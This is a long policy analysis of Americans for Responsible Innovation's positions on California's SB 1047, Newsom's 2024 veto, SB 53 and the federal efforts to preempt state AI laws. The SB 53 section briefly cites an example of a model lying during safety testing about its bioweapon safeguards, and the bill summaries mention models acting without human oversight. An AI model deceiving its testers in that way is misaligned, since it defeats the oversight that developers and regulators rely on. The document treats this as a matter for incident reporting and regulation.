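# Americans for Responsible Innovation on California's SB 1047, Newsom's Veto and SB 53

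## ARI, SB 1047 and the evidence of ARI's support before the veto

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a US nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, mostly in Congress. Its president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. MacKenzie's ARI press release, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Legislation*, describes the group's purpose as "policy advocacy in the public interest", with a focus on emerging technologies such as AI. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

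The documents from before the veto neither confirm nor rule out that ARI backed SB 1047, although its interests make that a natural assumption. Interpreting them takes some knowledge of the bill, because a group can like several of its parts without endorsing the whole.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models." Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A June 2024 staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody was yet known to have built.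 A state agency could change the FLOP threshold by regulation from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold, apart from an adjustment for inflation.

A model could also meet the definition through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that went with it. Below the FLOP threshold, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could carry that responsibility. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training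 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The final text also has a gap. Its definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" repeats the $10 million figure, so read literally, a cheaply fine-tuned copy is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This looks like a drafting slip, and the bill required courts to construe it liberally.

SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

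Before training a model covered by SB 1047, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant halting the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers. The protocol had to set out the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

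Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records that a third party could replicate, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release and any use inside the company beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

Much of this depended on the phrase "reasonable care", which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* calls "the default standard in common law". A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models. The developer would not have had to prove that its model was safe. The comparison with other firms tied the standard to industry practice, so if other laboratories had improved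 their testing, a developer that lagged behind would have been in a weaker legal position without any change in the law.

Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the model acting on its own without a user's request.

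The bill's whistleblower section barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner. This protection went further than the rest of the bill, applying even to models too small to count as "covered" models. It also applied when the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

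The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's purpose, and be able to cut that customer off. The requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

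The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million floor. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would give academic researchers and startups access to computing power. CalCompute depended on money from a later state budget.

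### The August amendments and the votes

Several descriptions of SB 1047 still in circulation fit its earlier drafts better than the text Newsom received. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses of them, so readers can compare the June and July drafts with the final text.

| Subject | June and July drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
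| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves rules from an existing agency |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General |
| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning rule | FLOP threshold alone | FLOP threshold plus a cost above $10 million |
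| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for access to covered models and clusters | No such rule |
| CalCompute | Consultants plan and create the cluster | A consortium drafts a framework for it |

Most of these changes favoured developers, although the audit date became two years earlier. The most important was the removal of the Frontier Model Division, which would have been the first California office devoted to overseeing advanced AI, with power to charge fees and review every certification. The Assembly floor analysis of August 22 still quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about "potential criminal liability", although the perjury clause had already been removed.

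The bill passed every vote comfortably. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records a vote of 32 to 1 in the Senate on May 21, followed by votes of 8 to 0, 9 to 1 and 11 to 3 in three Assembly committees. The full Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. The growing number of "no" votes reflects a summer of heavy lobbying. Kohler (2024) observed in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that by then the bill had set off a wider argument about whether a state should regulate AI at all.

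### Supporters and opponents

Three organisations co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they promoted the bill alongside its author: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and many AI safety groups and small technology firms registered support. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee turned whistleblower, also backed it, citing its whistleblower protections as one reason. Elon Musk backed the bill in late August, according to Hetzner's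 *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024).

Supporters' best argument was that the bill required little that the companies had not already promised. The large laboratories had publicly committed to safety testing, and in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener presented the bill as a way to formalize those commitments. Unlike a legal duty, a voluntary promise can lapse when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Supporters added that for harms on this scale, a penalty after the event comes too late to be of much use.

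Meta, Google, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, along with most of the large business associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) objected that it held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology and drew attention away from the people who misuse it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) granted that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith, but argued that it was still basically flawed because it regulated the development of models. On this view, lawmakers should regulate the dangerous uses of general-purpose models, since most of their countless uses are harmless. Y Combinator called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Assembly committee's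 staff also conceded that models of that size might be harmless.

The August amendments narrowed this dispute but did not settle it. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence when a stranger misused its model, which answers the harsher claims about liability. But it would still have had to defend itself in court over the stranger's actions, and the opponents thought no developer should have to.

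A separate objection concerned who should act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and a duplicate of federal work. Some of California's Democrats in Congress agreed. Eight of them asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which CCIA quoted in a coalition letter against the amended version. This was the awkward part of the debate for ARI, because it works on Congress and would need these members' help there.

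### Did ARI endorse SB 1047?

A formal endorsement leaves a record, such as a letter to a committee or the governor, a signature on a joint letter, or a dated statement that the organisation supports the bill. Agreement with the bill's aims, or with one of its provisions, is weaker than an endorsement.

An organisation that wants the legislature to know its position on a bill writes to the committee before the hearing, and staff add its name to the bill analysis. Three such lists survive from 2024, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) for the April 2 hearing, the privacy committee's analysis for June 18, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for early July. None of them names ARI as a supporter. ARI is also not among the opponents listed in April or June, or among the groups that offered support in June on condition of amendments. The Assembly floor analysis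 of August 22 quotes both supporters and opponents but lists no registered supporters, so it doesn't show whether ARI had registered its support.

Absence from a single list proves little. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, appears as a supporter on the April and July lists but not the June one, and it is very unlikely that it dropped its support for those few weeks. ARI's absence from all three lists is better evidence, and the most likely explanation is that ARI never sent the committees a letter of support.

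Some organisations that were not on the committee lists declared their positions only in August and September, when the bill took its final form and the pressure moved from the legislature to Newsom. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group focused on federal policy, sent him an open letter on September 3. *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024) urged him to sign what it called a "remarkably light-touch piece of legislation". Public Citizen, Accountable Tech, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Incarcerated Nation Network joined the Center in the letter. None of the five had registered support with the three committees, so the committee lists could have missed an ARI endorsement too. However, the letter does not name ARI as a partner.

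ARI's later statements are mild evidence that it did not endorse the bill. In the press release on the veto, MacKenzie wrote that the bill had drawn support "from celebrities and some in the tech industry" and did not mention ARI as a supporter. A group that had campaigned for a bill would normally say so on the day it failed. After the veto, ARI did press Congress to adopt whistleblower protections like those in SB 1047, as *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports. This shows clear sympathy with one provision, but it is not evidence of support for the whole bill, because several of the bill's opponents in Congress liked the same provision.

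None of these documents records ARI endorsing or opposing the bill before September 29, 2024. They would not show a remark by Carson in an interview or a line in an ARI newsletter that August. If such a statement exists, its date and wording would matter, because praising the bill's goals in May, when it still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, is different from asking Newsom in September to sign the amended text. ARI's focus on Congress might explain why it stayed out of the debate in Sacramento, but that is a guess, and the Center for AI Policy wrote to the governor despite having much the same focus.

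## ARI's response to the veto, September and October 2024

Newsom returned SB 1047 unsigned on September 29, but he accepted much of what its supporters believed about the problem. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He also thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

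### Newsom's reasons and the supporters' replies

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 regulated models based on their cost and computing power rather than the risks of their use. Its standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. On this view, it would have held a large model that answers customer-service questions to strict standards, but not a small one that helps run a power grid.

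The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill did not regulate functions. It addressed whether a model was safe to release, and left customers free to use it as they liked. A general-purpose model has no fixed use for a regulator to inspect, and once its weights are public, nobody can enforce limits on what people do with it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gave the example of a terrorist group that fine-tunes a model released by Meta. A rule about uses would put the legal duty on the terrorists, who are unlikely to comply.

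This reply is convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed, where the danger comes from the person using the model. It is less convincing for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can identify and fine. But SB 1047 did not prevent separate laws for those cases. In August, Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, including one that required impact assessments for automated decision tools. Some of the bill's critics also disliked Newsom's alternative. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, warned that rules for each use would overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork, as he thought California's rules for state contractors already did.

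Newsom also argued that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as large ones, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". Supporters mostly responded that they doubted he meant it. Both bloggers pointed out that opponents had spent months complaining about burdens on small developers, and that nobody had asked for a wider bill. Pelosi's reaction weakened his case. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", whom a wider bill would have burdened.

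Whatever Newsom's motives, his point about small models has some merit. Developers can cheaply pass on a large model's capabilities through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate it. SB 1047 only partly addressed this. Regulators could have lowered its computing threshold but not its cost floor, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have escaped the law. Wiener had defended the threshold in August on the grounds that the largest models have the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. That is a good reason to regulate them first, but it doesn't show that smaller models are safe.

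Wiener answered the objection about false security by arguing that the veto left the public even less secure. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he wrote that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This slightly overstates the gap, because the common law of torts already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) noted in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Without the bill, however, courts would apply that duty mainly after someone had suffered harm, and no law would require a developer to test a model first.

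Finally, Newsom wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities and risks are heading. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

The same day, Newsom announced a group of experts to supply the analysis. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious of the choice of Li. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and ran an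 AI startup that had raised $230 million. The group's report nevertheless became part of the background to SB 53 the following year.

### ARI's press statement

ARI took up none of these arguments. MacKenzie gave its press release a plain headline and the subheading "Congress must pass nationwide AI policy framework". He described the bill as a requirement for the largest developers to adopt safeguards that make critical harms less likely, a description its supporters would have accepted. He did not mention Newsom's reasons for rejecting it.

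In the release, Carson said the "intense debate" over SB 1047 showed that people want lawmakers "to get this right". He said the issue affects the innovation economy, national security and "all fifty states, not just California". He mentioned the veto only in passing, saying that while "Governor Newsom vetoed this bill, Congress has an opportunity" to pass legislation for the whole country. He added that the debate was "just getting started".

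Carson neither endorsed SB 1047 in this statement nor faulted Newsom for vetoing it. "Get this right" could mean that the bill was flawed in some way, or that the veto left work unfinished. Newsom used almost the same words at the end of his veto message. Carson's emphasis on fifty states suggests that he thought one state's law would not be enough, but he did not say that California should have refrained from legislating.

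MacKenzie ended with three federal efforts that had made progress that year with support from both parties. He gave no bill numbers, so any identification is an inference, but each description fits a measure then before Congress:

- **The AI Safety Institute.** ARI wanted Congress to "fully fund" this body, which developed ways to test advanced models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would have given the institute a basis in law. The phrase may also refer to the annual spending bills.
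- **Third-party audits.** The likely match is the VET AI Act, another Senate bill, under which NIST would have written voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators of AI systems.
- **Export controls.** The ENFORCE Act, a House bill, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to restrict exports of AI systems.

All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2025, Matsui (2025) wrote that the federal government had still not enacted any comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability.

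Even if all three had passed, they would only have given an agency more money, created voluntary audit guidelines and tightened export rules. Unlike SB 1047, they would not have required American developers to test models for catastrophic risks before releasing them domestically. Carson's call for a nationwide framework was therefore more ambitious than the examples that followed it.

### How other groups reacted

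ARI's response was more restrained than those of groups that had campaigned for the bill. Accountable Tech (2024), which had collected more than 7,300 signatures on a petition to Newsom, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" and said the governor had "caved to industry pressure". Wiener called it "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The bill's three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), in which Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Their list of the bill's supporters does not name ARI, though it ends with "and more".

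The Center for AI Policy is the most useful comparison because it has a similar federal focus. In *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), the Center accused Newsom of putting corporate interests above public safety. It asked him to reconsider and to work with California's legislators on similar measures in the next session. ARI made no request of Newsom or the legislature.

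Groups that opposed SB 1047 welcomed the veto. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called it "the right decision for California's digital economy". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said it was grateful to Newsom and that the bill had "missed the mark in key ways". The chamber wanted future state policies to conform to national standards.

ITIF and ARI both wanted Congress to act next, but only ITIF said what should happen to state laws. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, asked Congress to preempt (override) future state laws on AI and criticized Newsom for suggesting that California might act alone. Carson asked for national legislation without saying whether it should replace state laws. A reader in October 2024 could have taken "nationwide framework" to mean either a minimum standard that states might exceed or a single rule that barred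 them from setting their own.

Anthropic's response was the closest in tone to ARI's statement. The company had helped shape the August amendments but had not formally endorsed the bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark, whom thezvi quotes, avoided criticizing Newsom and looked forward to finding a consensus the next year. Unlike Carson, Clark also called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step", and said that its core requirement, published safety policies with some way to check them, was a prerequisite for a thriving industry.

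### What the members of Congress had objected to

Later that week ARI wrote to some of the Californians in Congress who had asked for the veto. Their objections went back to August 7, when Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers had no standard test that could reliably show whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied their liability to guidance on such tests.

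Lofgren also thought the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She expected developers to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if the law held them liable for what other people did with the models. She feared that companies would leave California or decline to release models there.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues made much the same case to Newsom and asked for a veto. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* names the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they acknowledged to the governor that their request was unusual for members of Congress.

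In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" in the August amendments but still opposed the bill. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal override, but that the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

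Wiener had already answered several of these points. He pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft on managing misuse risks in July, and he argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything. The bill applied to companies that did business in California, so moving their headquarters would not have exempted them. He also noted that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. The members had the most difficulty answering this last point, and ARI raised the same weakness more politely in its letter.

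### ARI's letter and the whistleblower argument

Carson's letter probably dates from October 3, 2024. MacKenzie gave the day only as "Thursday", and October 3 was the first Thursday after the veto. That morning, Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter reminding members that they had urged a veto by "citing ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies". The date and the recipients fit ARI's letter.

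In the two paragraphs that MacKenzie reproduced, Carson argued that the members had opposed SB 1047 but supported AI governance in general and some of the bill's provisions, especially its whistleblower protections, so they should lead on those provisions in Congress. He added that current and former employees of leading AI companies had been calling all year for "right to warn" laws, which would protect staff who report dangers. He wrote that restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept employees from telling federal officials about risks.

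The premise was accurate for Lofgren and Eshoo. Lofgren had backed the whistleblower provisions in her letter of August 7, and she and Eshoo did so again on August 19, citing a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from raising safety concerns. The premise was less accurate for Pelosi, the only recipient MacKenzie named. She had not signed any of these letters and had opposed the bill in a separate statement, calling it "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024).

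Whistleblower protection was a shrewd choice, because the members' main objections to SB 1047 do not apply to it. An employee can report that managers ignored an alarming test result without an agreed national benchmark, and protecting that employee does not make anyone liable for a stranger's use of an open model. The choice also let Carson ask for something from the bill without reopening the argument over the veto. In August, Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight* had also urged these members to put their energy into federal legislation, but unlike Carson, Gandhi had asked them, on behalf of Encode Justice, to withdraw their opposition to SB 1047 as well.

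The whistleblower provision would have done less alone than as part of SB 1047, however. Under the bill, an employee could have told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General could have gone to court. With only a whistleblower law, officials might learn that a company had skipped its safety tests but find that it had broken no rule.

None of the members who had asked for the veto appears to have introduced a whistleblower bill in the last three months of that Congress. As Democrats in a Republican House, they had little control over its agenda, and Eshoo and Cárdenas retired in January 2025. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led the House version, but neither had signed the August letter to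 Newsom. In December 2025 Transparency International U.S. (2025) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

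## SB 53 and the dispute over state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

### From the veto to the signing

The experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto issued a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither backed nor opposed any bill. It offered eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' expertise about safety, but developers should disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Its proposed remedies included published safety practices and test results, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release.

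The report also set a looser standard of evidence than Newsom had in his veto message. Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. By that standard, a legislature can act before a catastrophe, as Wiener had wanted to do in 2024. They also called legal thresholds imperfect but necessary, including those based on computing power, which Newsom had criticized.

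Wiener already had a smaller bill under way. At first, SB 53 combined whistleblower protection with CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28. He added the transparency rules on July 9, in amendments that his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented as putting the working group's recommendations into law. Because these amendments came later, the May vote doesn't show how senators viewed the safety provisions.

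According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly passed the expanded bill 45 to 7 on September 12. It had passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16, so SB 53 drew fewer votes against it but no more in favor. By then Wiener had softened parts of the July text. Developers would report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. The Attorney General would also no longer be able to change by regulation which developers the bill covered, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature each year.

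Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the working group said the law moved the state towards the principles in their report.

### What SB 53 requires

The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

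A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, and the company decides what to say about them. Once the company has published its framework, it can be fined for breaking it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Only large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models.

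Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Members of the public can also file reports. Reportable incidents include some kinds of deception by a model. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against helping with bioweapons work. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

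Employers may not stop covered employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible managers, or punish them for doing so. Wiener included contractors in this protection in his July summary, but mentioned only employees in September. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

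### Was the law too weak?

SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with its requirements for a shutdown capability and an annual independent audit. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, up from 72 hours in SB 1047. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

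A critic could add that SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The working group had named third-party evaluations as one of the main ways to make the industry more open, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use an outside auditor. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports written by the companies themselves, and the Attorney General's willingness to investigate. A company can also write a framework that is easy to comply with.

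SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's, but it is stricter in one respect. A developer can be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish a required document or for making a false statement, before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's civil penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat.

Defenders of the narrow approach say that regulators do not yet know enough to prescribe technical standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California chose to start with structured transparency and build the evidence from there. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, made a similar case to the legislature and repeated the argument from 2024 that the large companies were already voluntarily doing more than the bill required. If so, the law's benefit is modest, though SB 1047, which offered more, never became law.

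Eight business groups registered opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an association of technology executives. The Semafor column *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* accepted that the bill was simple but warned that legislators might eventually drive away an industry the state depends on for tax revenue.

### ARI and the SB 53 campaign

Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project led the campaign for SB 53. Encode welcomed the July amendments on the day Wiener announced them (Encode AI, 2025). On the day of the signing, Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) emphasized CalCompute as much as safety.

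The Senate floor analysis lists 48 supporters, as verified on September 9, 2025. They include the state's labor federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and many AI safety groups. ARI is not listed among the supporters or the eight opponents. Wiener's release after the bill passed quotes researchers, company founders and advocates, but nobody from ARI. None of the people who reviewed the working group's draft is identified with ARI.

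There is no known ARI letter on SB 53, ARI comment to the working group, or ARI statement on the bill's passage or signing. This does not prove that ARI was silent. The working group also took comments through a feedback form, which the list of reviewers would not reflect, and a letter sent to Newsom after September 9 would have been too late to appear in the floor analysis. The list of supporters is also incomplete, since it omits Anthropic, which Semafor reported had endorsed the bill.

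Still, ARI's federal focus explains its absence less well than it did in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, which had a similar focus, did register support this time. The previous October, Carson had also urged California's members of Congress to take up the kind of whistleblower protection that the bill contained. ARI was on good terms with the bill's supporters, since it was working with Encode and Common Sense Media that summer to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws.

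### The moratorium and the executive order

A moratorium in the 2025 federal budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. If it had passed, California could have enacted SB 53 but might not have been able to enforce it.

ARI opposed the moratorium early and prominently. With Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, it organized a June 3 letter in which 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the moratorium, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent. ARI also signed a joint letter in which advocacy groups, led by Common Sense Media, objected to making such a far-reaching change in a rushed budget bill.

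In MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, Carson said there was room to debate "preemption of a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework along with it. He objected that the moratorium was too broad and "fails on all counts". This partly answers the question about state laws that he had left open after the veto. It also means that ARI's campaign against the moratorium was not an endorsement of SB 53. That law is an obvious candidate for targeted preemption because a federal framework for frontier AI would deal with the same risks.

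The US Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie credited ARI with helping to organize a coalition of more than 130 groups and gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. Governors, state attorneys general and children's safety groups had also opposed the measure, so it is hard to say how much difference ARI made. Carson concluded that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". On July 9, Wiener cited the vote when he expanded SB 53.

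Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard". ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, predicted "broad-based opposition" in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill would not include the measure. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* listed parents, unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers among those who had fought it.

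On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to cut broadband funding to states that had passed them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, Carson said the order was "going to hit a brick wall in the courts" because it relied on too broad a reading of Congress's power over interstate commerce. In PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, Wiener said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court".

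SB 53 had been law for more than two months by then, and Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, cited it as an example of the state rules at stake. Carson did not mention SB 53 and spoke instead of safeguards for children, workers and consumers, which are easier to defend to voters than a law about catastrophic risk.

### The 2026 bills and the case for one national rule

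The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws offered the states little in return. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

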